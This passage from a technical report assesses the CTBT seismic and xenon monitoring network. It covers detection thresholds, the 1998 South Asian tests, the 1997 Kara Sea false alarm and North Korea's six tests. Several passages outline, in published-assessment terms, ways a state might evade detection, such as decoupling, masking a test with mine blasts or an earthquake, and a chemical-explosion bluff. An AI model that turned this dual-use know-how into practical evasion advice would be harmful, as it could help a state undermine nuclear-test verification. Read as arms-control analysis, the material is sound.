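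Location accuracy fell well short of the goal. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), the GSE's own account of the trial, found that the uncertainty area for most events exceeded the treaty's 1,000-square-kilometre limit on inspection areas. For events of magnitude 4 to 4.5, it averaged about 8,000 square kilometres worldwide at 90% confidence. The experts blamed uneven coverage and a network that had not yet been calibrated, which involves measuring how fast seismic waves actually travel to each station. Locations improved markedly in small calibration trials.

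The GSE's report also records a good deal of ordinary trouble:

- The software missed 15% of the events in the final bulletin, and analysts had to add them.
- Only France and Japan kept data flowing to the centre more than 99% of the time for long periods. Power cuts, lightning and equipment failures at the stations caused most of the losses.
- A disk failure in May 1995 put the centre out of action for a week.
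- The bulletin gave most events a default depth of zero, so analysts could not use depth to rule out explosions.
- The centre could measure surface waves for fewer than 10% of events.

Because of the last two problems, the trial network in 1996 was much better at detecting events than at identifying them. Some of this had improved by 2000, when the share of events that analysts had to add had fallen to about 10%, and North and Stead judged that performance agreed with the theoretical predictions. When two teams of analysts independently processed the same data in an experiment, their bulletins differed mainly on events near the threshold, as one would expect.

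### The one-kiloton aim

According to the National Academy of Sciences, planners intended the network to support monitoring down to about 1 kt but never formally specified this. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) describes the aim as detecting and characterising explosions of about magnitude 4 and above, roughly 1 kt in rock that transmits the shock well. A state can build a simple first-generation weapon without testing, but it would almost certainly need tests to develop thermonuclear weapons or warheads that fit on a missile. The network was supposed to deter those tests.

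The aim also reflected seismologists' monitoring experience, which during the two decades of planning came almost entirely from teleseismic waves. The planners spaced the stations closely enough to record regional waves as well, and expected these to work better at low yields, but how much better became clear only when the network was partly running. The kiloton figure was therefore a goal that designers were fairly sure of meeting, and readers could infer little from it about the smallest test the network could detect.

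Critics of the treaty nevertheless treated it as the limit. In October 1999 the US Senate voted against ratification, partly over concerns about monitoring. General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who was advising the president on the treaty, then asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the technical objections. Its panel included three former directors of American weapons laboratories.

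### The 2002 maps

The Center for Monitoring Research, which ran the prototype data centre, computed the panel's map using measured noise and experience of running the stations. It assumed that all 50 primary stations were working. The detection threshold on the map is between mb 3 and 3.5, or lower, over Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa.

To convert magnitudes to yields, the panel chose round numbers between the results of the Semipalatinsk and fixed-depth formulas, mostly closer to the fixed-depth one. It took magnitude 3.5 as about 100 tons, 3.25 as about 60 tons and 3.0 as about 30 tons. These conversions put the threshold for most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa at 30 to 60 tons in hard rock. The panel's main conclusion was more cautious. The Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, which reprints the panel's summary,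 gives 100 tons in hard rock, a tenth of the design aim, anywhere in those regions, and 10 tons or less at some places of interest such as Novaya Zemlya.

The panel also estimated that if the centre continuously searched data from the 120 auxiliary stations, thresholds would fall by about 0.25 magnitude units across Europe, Asia and North Africa, and from about 3.25 to 2.75 in Iran. This was the cheapest improvement available because the stations already had satellite links. It would require more analysis, however, because a more sensitive network also detects more earthquakes. About 60,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 3, roughly eight times as many as reach magnitude 4.

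NORSAR's *Estimating global and regional IMS detection capability* (2002) addressed the same problem using recorded noise. NORSAR measured the noise at each working station during a quiet 40-minute period on 29 June 2001 and assigned typical values to stations that were sending no data or not yet built. It then calculated the three-station threshold for the full network, which it counted as 49 primary stations. The result agreed well with that of an established simulation program. NORSAR repeated the calculation for 7 July 2001, when 35 of the 49 stations were in operation and several of those were sending no data.

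The missing stations raised the threshold by an average of only 0.06 magnitude units, which means a signal had to be about 15% stronger to be detected. The largest increase, 0.47 units, was in southwest Asia. NORSAR explained that most of the sensitive arrays were already in place, but warned that the noise levels it had assigned to absent stations were uncertain. The agreement with the simulation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations had to assume how much of the signal each path absorbs, and only real events can test that assumption.

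On the same day in July, an earthquake struck near the coast of Peru, and NORSAR used it to measure how much a large earthquake degrades the network. Shortly after it began, the threshold had risen by more than one unit over South America and neighbouring regions, and by 1.9 units near the epicentre, where an event would have needed about 80 times the usual amplitude to be detectable. Such losses can last tens of minutes. In principle a state could hide a test this way, but it would have to keep a device ready for months until a suitable earthquake happened, then fire within minutes. The Academy's panel thought modern stations had made this far harder, because even the largest distant earthquakes do not reliably drown out regional waves.

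For the Korean peninsula, the Academy's figures for Asia imply a threshold of mb 3.0 to 3.5, or 30 to 100 tons in hard rock, with a complete network, but the network was not complete. *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat* (Hafemeister, 2007) reports that the CTBTO held a system-wide test in December 2005 with 32 primary stations. In East Asia, southern South America and Australia, the threshold was 0.3 magnitude units above the final goal, a much larger shortfall than NORSAR's worldwide average suggests.

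Adding 0.3 magnitude units to the Academy's range gives about 3.3 to 3.8 for Korea. At a fixed depth, this doubles the corresponding yields, to between 60 and 200 tons. This is the best estimate one can derive from the record as it stood ten months before North Korea's first test. It combines two regional figures, and the actual threshold on 9 October 2006 also depended on that day's noise.

### What experts agreed on, and what they did not

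The panel's assessment had two parts. The first covered tests conducted as the nuclear powers had usually done, in close contact with the rock and with no attempt to hide the signal. For these tests, the panel found considerable agreement among experts, and monitoring capabilities significantly better than most people believed. Hafemeister lists estimates going back to 1982 that are consistent with the panel's.

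Experts disagreed about evasion, both over whether the proposed methods would work in practice and over whether a state could learn anything useful from tests small enough to hide. The panel reported that the monitoring community had struggled to agree on a maximum yield that an evader could conceal, but the panel itself judged that a state could not confidently hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kt. Most of the argument concerned decoupling.

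The only other method the panel took seriously was firing the device in a mine alongside a large chemical blast. If the mine fired its charges in the usual rapid sequence, the nuclear yield could not exceed about 10% of the chemical total. A single huge chemical charge could hide more, but such charges are so rare that one would attract suspicion. The panel concluded that the seismic signal would have to stay below about magnitude 3.5. So a tester who wanted to reach a kiloton would need a cavity as well. The treaty asks states to report single blasts of 300 tons or more, but only voluntarily, so a government could say that a suspicious signal came from a chemical explosion and outsiders could not easily check.

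None of the trials had tested the network against evasion. Nearly all the events in the prototype's bulletins were earthquakes and mine blasts. International Information Programs, a US government publisher, counted 13 nuclear tests among more than 82,000 events recorded since 1995. France, China, India and Pakistan carried out those 13 tests openly.

### May 1998

India announced three simultaneous nuclear explosions on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan announced its own tests on 28 and 30 May. More than 60 stations recorded the Indian explosions and Pakistan's first tests, and more than 50 recorded Pakistan's smaller test on 30 May. Physics World reports that only 61% of the seismic stations were running at the time and that the system detected all three events automatically. Later analysis located them to within 10 km. This was an easy test of detection because the Indian signal of 11 May measured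 about mb 5.2, far above any published threshold.

Estimating the yield was harder. The table below applies the Semipalatinsk and Nevada formulas to the yields India announced for its tests, including its first in 1974.

| Indian test | Announced yield | Expected mb, Semipalatinsk formula | Expected mb, Nevada formula | Recorded mb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 12 kt | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 11 May 1998 | 55 kt in total | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
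| 13 May 1998 | 0.8 kt in total | 4.4 | 4.0 | no signal |

The signal of 11 May was too small for 55 kt under either formula. Seismograms of earthquakes suggest that the region around India's test site transmits waves well, so the Semipalatinsk figure is more relevant and the discrepancy is large. Van der Vink and colleagues estimated 12 kt, with a range of 5 to 25 kt because nobody had calibrated the site. They also compared the 1998 explosions with India's 1974 test, which did not require calibration. A Canadian array had recorded both, and the signals suggested a yield ratio of about two. Even if the 1974 test really was 12 kt, the 1998 total would be about 24 kt, less than half the claim. Indian officials replied that waves from the separate explosions had interfered with one another. Van der Vink and colleagues rejected this because stations in many directions had recorded the waves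 over a wide range of frequencies. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated* reported that outside specialists also endorsed a later study finding that India and Pakistan had both exaggerated.

Experts could not tell from the records how many devices India had fired. According to Physics World's *Fallout from nuclear tests continues*, the signal looked like one smooth spike, but experts expected several simultaneous explosions to change it only subtly.

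India announced that it had set off two more simultaneous explosions at 06:51 GMT on 13 May, of 0.2 to 0.6 kt each, but no station recorded them. The best evidence came from a station at Nilore in Pakistan, 750 km from the test site, that belonged to a scientific network and not to the treaty's. The signal of 11 May had been 600 times the noise there, and van der Vink and colleagues concluded that any event at the test site above magnitude 2.5 should have shown. The Academy's panel said that any signal on 13 May was at least 500 times smaller than the one two days before. A factor of 500 is 2.7 magnitude units, which also puts the limit at magnitude 2.5.

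In hard rock, magnitude 2.5 corresponds to a yield of about 10 tons. India had announced a yield of 800 tons, which should have produced a magnitude of at least 4.0, with 30 times the amplitude of a magnitude 2.5 event. Raising the limit by half a unit to 3.0, to allow for a signal that stands clearly above the noise, still leaves a tenfold gap in amplitude.

Indian press releases later said that the explosions were in a sand dune. Loose, dry sand does muffle explosions, and by the Academy's rule of thumb, 800 tons in sand might look like 80 tons in hard rock. That should still produce a magnitude of 3.2 to 3.6, depending on the formula. Van der Vink and colleagues made what they called a generous allowance for geology and estimated a maximum of 100 tons, an eighth of the announced total. The Academy's panel found no sign that India had tried to conceal the tests, and concealment seems unlikely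 because India announced them.

The most likely explanation is that the explosions were far smaller than announced, and they may not have been nuclear. Some experts suggested that India had set off conventional explosives around nuclear material without starting a chain reaction, which the treaty allows. Seismologists cannot use seismic records to distinguish such an experiment from a nuclear explosion of a few tons.

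Frank Gaffney's Center for Security Policy, which opposed the treaty, instead concluded on 19 May that India or any other state could be reasonably sure of getting away with such tests. The journal Science consulted a dozen specialists from government and private laboratories, who said that the network should easily have detected 800 tons, although its design limit was 1,000. Most thought it would have picked up 100 to 200 tons. If they were right, the lack of a signal was evidence against India's claim. Gaffney's conclusion held only if the claim was true, and India was the only source for it. Because nobody outside India knew what, if anything, there was to detect, 13 May cannot count as either a success or a failure for the network.

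### A false alarm in the Kara Sea

On 14 and 16 August 1997, nine months before the Indian tests, American satellites saw activity at Russia's Novaya Zemlya test site that, according to press reports, was a "dead ringer" for preparations for a nuclear test. On the morning of 16 August, seismic stations recorded a magnitude 3.5 event in the area. Four days later the United States told Russia that it had probably carried out an underground nuclear explosion. But the event was an earthquake under the Kara Sea, more than 130 km from the test site.

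American analysts made this mistake partly because one of the stations they used to watch Novaya Zemlya, at Lahti in Finland, was almost exactly as far from the earthquake as from the test site. The gap between the P and S waves therefore matched the gap from a Soviet test at the site in October 1990. The analysts also used only stations in their own monitoring system, and their error ellipse contained both the earthquake and the test site. Together with the satellite pictures, this seemed to confirm a nuclear test.

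Other data that contradicted it were already available. At Kevo, also in Finland, the P and S waves showed that the event was at least 80 km from the test site. The S wave was also large compared with the P wave, as in an earthquake and unlike in earlier nuclear tests recorded at the same station. The prototype data centre located the event from three stations within an hour, and refined the location with a fourth station after four hours, a fifth after ten and eventually a sixth. Van der Vink and colleagues argue that with the same procedure, American analysts would have known within the first few hours that the event was offshore.

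This was a good result for the published thresholds. An unfinished network had detected a magnitude 3.5 event at six stations, twice the number it needed, and located it well enough to rule out the test site. American analysts erred later, when they combined a few seismic records with intelligence that seemed to fit.

Lower thresholds make such coincidences more common. Novaya Zemlya has almost no earthquakes above magnitude 4, but it has some at 2.5 and below, which nearby stations can detect. Russia and the United States also kept conducting permitted experiments with conventional explosives at their test sites. The preparations look nearly the same from a satellite as those for a nuclear test. On the day of the second such American experiment, seismometers recorded four earthquakes at the Nevada Test Site.

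## 9 October 2006: North Korea's first test

No state had tested a nuclear device since Pakistan in May 1998. On 3 October 2006 North Korea said it would conduct a nuclear test. It fired the device at 01:35 GMT on 9 October, in a tunnel in its mountainous north-east, and announced the test the same day. This was the first nuclear explosion since the treaty's data centre opened in Vienna. Because North Korea did not hide the test, the result can be used to check the published thresholds for unconcealed explosions but has no bearing on evasion.

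In October 2006 the network had 180 of its planned 321 stations, or 56%, according to CTBTO's *Tremendous progress in the build-up of the CTBT's verification regime*. Hafemeister reports that the CTBTO had certified 36 of the 50 primary seismic stations by the end of the year and installed six more. KSRS, a primary station at Wonju in South Korea, was not yet sending data to Vienna on 9 October. This array is 437 km from the test site and turned out to be the network's most sensitive station for explosions there.

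### Detection and location

The data centre measured the explosion at mb 4.1, and the US Geological Survey at 4.2. CTBTO's *2009 DPRK nuclear test* gives the number of primary stations that detected it as 13, but the reviewed bulletin for the day lists 14. Robert Pearce, who was head of monitoring and data analysis at the data centre, wrote in *North Korea* that analysts added one primary station to the automatic list, so 13 is probably the automatic count and 14 the final one. Eight or so auxiliary stations bring the total to the 22 seismic stations in CTBTO's *The October 2006 DPRK event* (2009).

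*The Capability for Seismic Monitoring of the North Korean Test Site*, a 2007 analysis by Kværna, Ringdal and Baadshaug of NORSAR, lists the 14 stations with the signal-to-noise ratio at each. The last column gives the ratio for the six stations whose data they reprocessed to suit this site.

| Primary station | Distance (km) | Signal-to-noise, data centre | Signal-to-noise, reprocessed |
|---|---|---|---|
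| Matsushiro, Japan | 960 | 15.0 | 46.1 |
| Songino, Mongolia | 1,930 | 3.4 | |
| Makanchi, Kazakhstan | 3,740 | 4.4 | |
| FINES, Finland | 6,690 | 25.4 | 26.7 |
| Warramunga, Australia | 6,800 | 10.6 | 46.9 |
| Yellowknife, Canada | 7,200 | 4.8 | |
| Malin, Ukraine | 7,200 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Alice Springs, Australia | 7,210 | 9.8 | |
| NOA, Norway | 7,350 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| GERES, Germany | 8,190 | 7.5 | |
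| Stephens Creek, Australia | 8,200 | 4.6 | |
| Nevada, United States | 8,850 | 14.5 | 19.6 |
| Wyoming, United States | 9,010 | 8.0 | |
| La Paz, Bolivia | 16,790 | 5.0 | |

Only the Japanese array was within regional distance. Eleven of the 14 stations were more than 6,000 km away, and the wave that reached Bolivia had passed through the Earth's core. Distance did not reliably predict signal quality. In the data centre's routine processing, the clearest record came from Finland, seven times as far from the test as the Japanese array.

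The reprocessing helped most at Warramunga and Matsushiro, where choosing the best frequency band for the North Korean test site raised the signal-to-noise ratio by factors of about four and three, a gain of 0.5 to 0.6 magnitude units at each station. The analysts needed a real explosion at the site to choose those bands, so a network is least ready for the first test at a new site.

Governments received the first automatic list, with a time, place and magnitude, less than two hours after the explosion. The Geological Survey took about five hours to get a good location. The data centre's analysts issued their reviewed bulletin late on 11 October, meeting the schedule planned for when the treaty is in force. But Hafemeister reports that reviewed bulletins were running about eight days behind at the time, and the CTBTO conceded in its annual report that it had taken staff off other work to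 finish this one early. North Korea's announcement probably contributed to that decision. The automatic list is better evidence of how the system would have performed without a warning, because the software processes every day's data in the same way.

The automatic location had an error ellipse of 2,389 square kilometres, more than twice the 1,000 that the treaty allows for an inspection. Analysts then reviewed the signals and added the auxiliary stations, which reduced the ellipse to 880 square kilometres. Yao and colleagues (2018), in *North Korea Nuclear Tests*, later relocated the explosion to a point about 8 km from the data centre's location. Murphy, Kohl and colleagues (2010), in *Exploitation of the IMS and Other Data for a Comprehensive, Advanced Analysis*, combined seismic data with satellite images and the shape of the mountain, and placed it less than 7 km from the data centre's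 location. The data centre's error was therefore roughly half the radius of a circle with the same area as the ellipse, which is about 17 km. The Geological Survey's location was within 4 km of both later estimates.

### Three thresholds for the same day

The data centre publishes an hourly map of the network's detection threshold. The map for the hour of the test showed a threshold of about mb 3.5 at the North Korean site. Kværna, Ringdal and Baadshaug recalculated the threshold from the noise recorded at their selected stations, leaving out any that were not sending data to the centre that day. They got about 3.75 at the moment of the test and close to 4.0 for much of the day.

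The table sets the test against each figure. The last column uses the fixed-depth formula, which makes the test itself about 500 tons.

| Detection threshold | mb | Margin (test at mb 4.1) | How many times weaker the signal could have been | Yield at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre's hourly map | 3.5 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 125 tons |
| NORSAR, at 01:35 GMT | 3.75 | 0.35 | 2.2 | 225 tons |
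| NORSAR, much of the day | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 400 tons |

The test was above all three threshold figures, but only slightly above the last. If North Korea had fired the same device at a noisier time of day, the network would still have had just over a 90% chance of detecting it.

A single detection cannot settle which figure was correct, since the network would probably have detected an mb 4.1 explosion whichever it was. The signal-to-noise ratios are more informative. The third-highest in the data centre's processing was 14.5, in Nevada. The signal there could have been 3.6 times weaker (0.56 magnitude units) and still met the NORSAR analysts' cut-off of four times the noise. An explosion of about mb 3.5 would therefore have met the cut-off at three stations.

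That figure does not allow for chance variation in the signals. Repeating the step for all 14 stations, and combining the results with the usual formula for at least three detections and a scatter of 0.35, gives a 90% threshold of about 3.6. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least three stations detecting an explosion of mb 3.5 would have been about two in three. This is a rough calculation for one moment on one day, but the result falls between the hourly map's value and the NORSAR figure of 3.75. The NORSAR figure is probably a little too high, because it counts only seven stations and another eight also recorded the explosion.

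Ten months earlier, the published figures had implied a threshold of about 3.3 to 3.8 for Korea with the network incomplete. The estimates for the moment of the test, 3.5 to 3.75, are towards the upper end of that range, and the figure for much of the day is about 0.2 units above the range. That is a small error for such a rough forecast. The threshold also fell as the network grew. The National Research Council gives 3.4 for Asia in late 2007, when 38 primary stations were sending data, and expected the remaining stations to lower it by another 0.1 or 0.2.

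The explosion was smaller than the 1 kt that the monitoring network's planners had aimed to detect. The network had barely half its stations, but it detected the explosion at nearly five times as many primary stations as it needed.

### The array that was not connected

The Korea Institute of Geoscience and Mineral Resources later gave the NORSAR analysts about ten minutes of data from the KSRS array, recorded on the morning of the test. The signal was 195 times as strong as the noise, a ratio four times that of the best reprocessed record from any station connected at the time. KSRS began sending its data to Vienna at the end of October, and the analysts repeated their calculation for 15 November with KSRS included.

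They compared two measures. The monitoring threshold, the largest explosion that could have happened without showing in the records, fell by more than half a magnitude unit, from about 3.0 to typically 2.3 to 2.5. The detection threshold, which requires signals at three stations, was about 3.8, little changed from just under 4.0 in October. The comparison is not exact, because noise differed between the two days and a large earthquake in the Kuril Islands disturbed the records on the second. But adding the ten minutes of KSRS data to the records of 9 October had the same effect on both thresholds.

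The two thresholds respond differently because they depend on different stations. One very sensitive station is enough to rule out an explosion, however noisy the others are. The signal-to-noise ratio of 195 at KSRS corresponds to 2.3 magnitude units, so an explosion of mb 1.8 would have produced a signal there equal to the noise. Allowing for a scatter of 0.3 at 90% confidence adds about 0.4, giving 2.2 for KSRS alone, close to what the analysts found for the whole network. KSRS also records a clear S wave from the site, which gives a second check.

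The detection threshold depends on the third-best station. On the reprocessed ratios of 9 October, the best three connected stations were Warramunga, Matsushiro and FINES, and the signal at FINES would have fallen to four times the noise at about mb 3.3. Adding KSRS, which would have been the best station, makes Matsushiro the third-best, and the corresponding magnitude there is about 3.0. The threshold therefore falls by only about a quarter of a unit, even though KSRS itself would have detected an explosion of mb 2.4. A station ten times as sensitive, in place of KSRS, would have lowered the threshold by the same amount.

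Adding a second very sensitive station lowered the thresholds somewhat further. The analysts included data from Mudanjiang (MDJ), a station in north-east China 370 km from the test site, which Chinese and American institutions run jointly and which is not part of the treaty's network. Its signal on 9 October was 143 times the noise. With both stations, the detection threshold fell to about 3.5 and the monitoring threshold to about 2.0 on average. KSRS, MDJ and Matsushiro together did about as well as the full set. NORSAR's *Basic research on seismic and infrasonic monitoring of the European Arctic* (2008) also reports that the best three stations essentially determine the monitoring threshold. The distant stations are still useful as backups if one of the three fails or an earthquake elsewhere masks the signal.

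At a fixed depth, mb 3.8 corresponds to a yield of 250 tons and mb 2.4 to 10 tons. The NORSAR analysts concluded that the available stations would be unlikely to miss a coupled explosion of several tons at the North Korean site. This conclusion relied on extending formulas over several orders of magnitude, and the analysts warned that nobody knew whether North Korea could muffle an explosion there.

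Hafemeister gives a lower threshold for the region, 2 tons, citing work by the seismologists Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim. They relied on a set of underground chemical explosions in 1998, one of them of magnitude 1.9, which MDJ recorded from 289 km away. Like the Alaskan record of the Rainier test, this shows only that a good station can record such a signal, and the analysts knew when to look for it. The data centre might not have listed an event at either threshold, because its rules require more than one station.

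### How large the explosion was

The estimated yield depends on which formula is applied to a magnitude of 4.1 or 4.2, and nobody had calibration data for the site. The Kazakh formula gives 0.34 kt at mb 4.1 and 0.46 kt at 4.2. A formula for Novaya Zemlya, which the NORSAR analysts thought might also apply, gives 0.63 and 0.86 kt. Hayes and Kang (2006), in *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?*, applied a third formula to the CTBTO's first published magnitude of 4.0 and the American 4.2, and got 0.5 to 0.9 kt.

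Later studies have not narrowed the range much. Hafemeister gives 0.6 kt and Yao and colleagues 0.48 kt. Murphy and colleagues estimated 0.9 kt at a depth of about 200 metres. They compared recordings of this test and North Korea's 2009 test from the same regional stations, so the effects of the seismic waves' path largely cancelled. Including the earlier estimates, the highest is nearly three times the lowest.

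Whatever its exact yield, the explosion was far smaller than any other country's first test. Hayes and Kang list yields for those tests from about 9 kt for Pakistan to 60 kt for France. They thought the device had most likely partly failed, for instance because the chain reaction started before the explosives had fully compressed the plutonium. But they also allowed that North Korea might have been trying to build a small warhead, save scarce plutonium or limit leaks. The seismic data cannot show which explanation is right. The small size led some commentators to ask whether the explosion had been nuclear at all.

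### An explosion, and then a nuclear one

The data centre's bulletin for 9 October contained more than a hundred events. Under the agreed screening rules, its software could not class ten of them, including the North Korean event, as natural or otherwise harmless. Without an announcement, governments would also have had to consider the nine others around the world, although few could have been as close to a place already under satellite observation.

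The clearest evidence that the event was an explosion came from comparing P and S waves at nearby stations. Richards and Kim compared the MDJ record with that of a magnitude 4 earthquake in December 2004, at almost the same distance from the station. The explosion had a large, sudden P wave and weak S waves, and the earthquake had the reverse. Hafemeister reports that the difference was clear from 1 to 15 Hz. The CTBTO later published the same kind of comparison from Wonju, using an April 2002 earthquake less than 80 km from the test site. The earthquake's magnitude was 3.93 and the explosion's was 4.08, so neither size nor path explains the difference between the records.

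Neither station was sending data to Vienna that day. Of the 14 primary stations that detected the explosion, only Matsushiro was close enough for a regional comparison, and it lies across the Sea of Japan, where the crust blocks the S-type waves needed for the comparison. The treaty's primary stations detected the event without help, but identification relied on a station in an earthquake network and an array that was not yet connected. The treaty lets governments use any data they like for identification.

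The older method, comparing body waves with surface waves, did not give a clear answer. Murphy and colleagues measured a surface-wave magnitude of 2.93, much too large for an explosion of this size. The standard relation for explosions, surface-wave magnitude = 2.10 + log Y, converts this to about 7 kt, at least seven times the yield from body waves. An explosion can strengthen the surface waves by releasing strain already stored in the rock, but the effect they calculated was too small to explain the discrepancy. Another possible cause is that the relation came mostly from larger explosions in softer rock, in which case using it here repeated the mistake of applying Nevada's formula in Kazakhstan.

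Seismic records could not show that the explosion was nuclear. The proof came from radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce in several forms. Xenon reacts with almost nothing, so it escapes through cracks in the rock.

On 16 October the US Director of National Intelligence announced that air samples collected on 11 October contained radioactive debris, which confirmed an underground nuclear explosion with a yield of less than a kiloton. The announcement gave no measurements. Hafemeister puts the detection at about 300 radioactive xenon nuclei. Hayes and Kang point out that such samples can show whether a test was nuclear but reveal little about its size, because nobody outside North Korea knew how much of the gas had leaked.

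The treaty's monitoring network took longer to detect radioactive gas. Only ten of its planned 40 xenon stations existed in October 2006, all of them running as an experiment, and a Russian station in the plume's region was out of operation. About two weeks after the test, the station at Yellowknife in northern Canada recorded raised levels of xenon-133. The gas had crossed the Pacific, and with a half-life of about five days, only about a fifth of it would have remained. According to CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*, its analysts ran weather models and found the reading consistent with a release at the time and place of the explosion.

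The Yellowknife xenon-133 reading was convincing because the seismic stations had already supplied an exact time and place to test the weather models against. Hafemeister calls the reading proof that the explosion was nuclear, which is too strong for the reading alone, because reactors that make medical isotopes also release xenon-133. The National Research Council notes that these reactors trigger the network's highest alert level a few times a year.

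Detecting the gas was partly luck, because a tester may manage to keep it underground. The Council estimates that xenon would be detectable off-site from at least half of underground tests of around 1 kt or more, so up to half might not be detected this way. Gas detection was also much slower than seismic detection. The data centre's seismic stations located the explosion in under two hours, but the centre first posted the Yellowknife findings for governments on 30 October and briefed them on 10 November, a month after the test.

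## North Korea's five later tests, 2009 to 2017

North Korea tested five more devices after 2006, all at the same site, and announced every one. Each explosion was larger than the 2006 one, and the treaty's network kept growing. The network's seismic stations detected all five tests, but its xenon stations found little.

| Test | CTBTO magnitude (mb) | IMS seismic stations that detected it | Main yield estimates | Radioactive xenon |
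|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | 2–9 kt | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 94 | 6–16 kt | Nearly two months later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | About 100 | 7–16 kt | Seven weeks later in Japan, origin uncertain |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | Over 100 | 10–30 kt | None reported |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | Over 100 | 50–400 kt | Traces in South Korea within days, not conclusive |

The yield column leaves out the loosest official estimates, such as Russia's 10 to 20 kt for 2009.

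The 2009 test is the easiest to compare with the first, because its signal was only about 2.6 times as strong. According to the CTBTO's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test* (2009), issued the same day, 23 primary stations recorded it, compared with 13 in the same early count in 2006. The network had grown from 89 seismic stations to 130 between the tests. The first location estimate covered 860 square kilometres, down from 2,389 in 2006, and was already within the treaty's limit for an inspection.

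All five tests were far above the detection threshold. The National Research Council put that threshold at mb 3.4 for Asia, which is 1.1 units below the 2009 test and 2.7 below the 2017 test, so the signals were about 13 to 500 times as strong as detection required.

### The missing xenon

On the day of the 2009 test, the CTBTO expected to find xenon sooner than in 2006, when it had taken two weeks. It now had 22 xenon stations instead of ten, some nearby in China, Japan and Russia. But none recorded xenon that analysts could attribute to the test, and no government reported any. American intelligence, which had been certain about the 2006 test, said only that North Korea had "probably" conducted a nuclear explosion.

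The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea contained more than 99.9% of the radioactive material from the explosion. Its possible explanations include lessons from 2006, a larger device and luck. It also considers whether the explosion was nuclear. Geoffrey Forden of MIT calculated that North Korea could have filled a chamber with 2,500 tons of TNT in two months, using about four ten-ton truckloads a day. The seismologist Paul Richards thought a bluff technically possible but highly implausible, because several thousand tons of explosive would have had to go off at the same instant and outsiders would probably have noticed the preparations. Richards's argument is more convincing, but the seismograms alone could not show whether the explosion was nuclear.

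Xenon from the 2013 test was detected nearly two months after the explosion. In 2016 a Japanese station recorded xenon seven weeks after the January test. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2017) used weather models to show that this was compatible with a delayed release from the test site. This is limited evidence that the xenon came from the test, because Japan also receives xenon from reactors and isotope plants, and an unknown release time gives the models more freedom to fit. The delay also makes detection harder, because after seven weeks only about one part in 640 of the original xenon-133 remains, and about one part in 18 of the longer-lived xenon-131m.

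In 2017 South Korea's nuclear safety agency reported traces of xenon-133 within days, but could not say what kind of device had produced them.

If late and ambiguous traces count, outsiders detected xenon from four of North Korea's six tests, in line with the National Research Council's estimate of at least half. But the treaty's own stations detected xenon within weeks, and in a way that analysts could readily tie to the test, only in 2006, so a government that needed proof quickly would not have had it after any of the five later tests.

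By 2017 the lack of xenon mattered less. A chemical explosion of that size would have required a hundred thousand tons of TNT, and nobody could plausibly have hidden its delivery to a mountain under satellite observation. Xenon matters most for small explosions, which could believably be chemical.

### Why estimates for 2017 differ several-fold

Official estimates of the 2017 yield include 50 kt from South Korea's weather agency, 140 kt from American intelligence and 160 kt from Japan. NORSAR first estimated 120 kt and later revised this to about 250 kt. Much of the disagreement comes from different measurements of the magnitude. South Korea's agency measured 5.7, *Satellite radar observation of large surface collapses* (Baek, Jung and Kim, 2020) gives 6.1, and the US Geological Survey reported 6.3. A difference of 0.6 units is a factor of four in amplitude. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for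 each tenfold increase in yield, it is a factor of more than six in yield.

The choice of formula adds to this. The table uses both the Semipalatinsk formula, which has a constant of 4.45, and a formula for Russia's Novaya Zemlya site, which has a constant of 4.25.

| Magnitude | Measured by | Yield, Semipalatinsk formula | Yield, Novaya Zemlya formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | South Korea | 46 kt | 86 kt |
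| 6.1 | CTBTO | 160 kt | 290 kt |
| 6.3 | US Geological Survey | 290 kt | 540 kt |

South Korea's low yield estimate follows almost directly from the low magnitude it reported. *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the site as stable, ancient rock, which transmits P waves well. That favours the Semipalatinsk formula and a yield near the American and Japanese figures. But nobody has independently measured the yield of any North Korean test, as American and Soviet scientists did for each other's explosions in 1988.

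Depth is another unknown. Kim, Richards and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, describe a correction that some seismologists apply to the Novaya Zemlya formula:

mb = 4.25 + 0.75 log Y − 0.79 log (h / 120Y^⅓)

Here h is the depth in metres, and 120Y^⅓ is the depth at which testers would normally bury a device of yield Y. An unusually deep explosion produces a weaker signal, so the same magnitude implies a larger yield. For the 2009 test, the uncorrected formula gives 2.3 kt, and the correction raises this to 5.5 kt, assuming a depth of 490 metres. For the 2017 test, the corrected formula gives about 290 kt at 800 metres and 190 kt at 450 metres.

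Analysts have revised these choices without any new seismograms. Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources cut its yield estimate for the 2009 test from 13 to 5.4 kt, and for the 2013 test from 40 to 14 kt.

Comparing two tests at the same site cancels the constant in the magnitude-yield formula, but the estimate still depends on the slope. The 2017 signal was ten times as strong as that of September 2016, which implies 22 times the yield if the slope is 0.75 and ten times if it is 1. If the earlier test was 10 to 25 kt, the 2017 yield could be anywhere from 100 to 550 kt. A several-fold uncertainty is therefore normal for a site that nobody has calibrated, and it does not affect whether the network can detect a test there.

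The 2017 explosion also caused small earthquakes. Hong and colleagues count ten shallow events of magnitude 2.5 or more within 15 km of the test over the next five months, in an area that had been seismically quiet. Analysts had to check that none was a seventh test.

### Re-estimating the threshold

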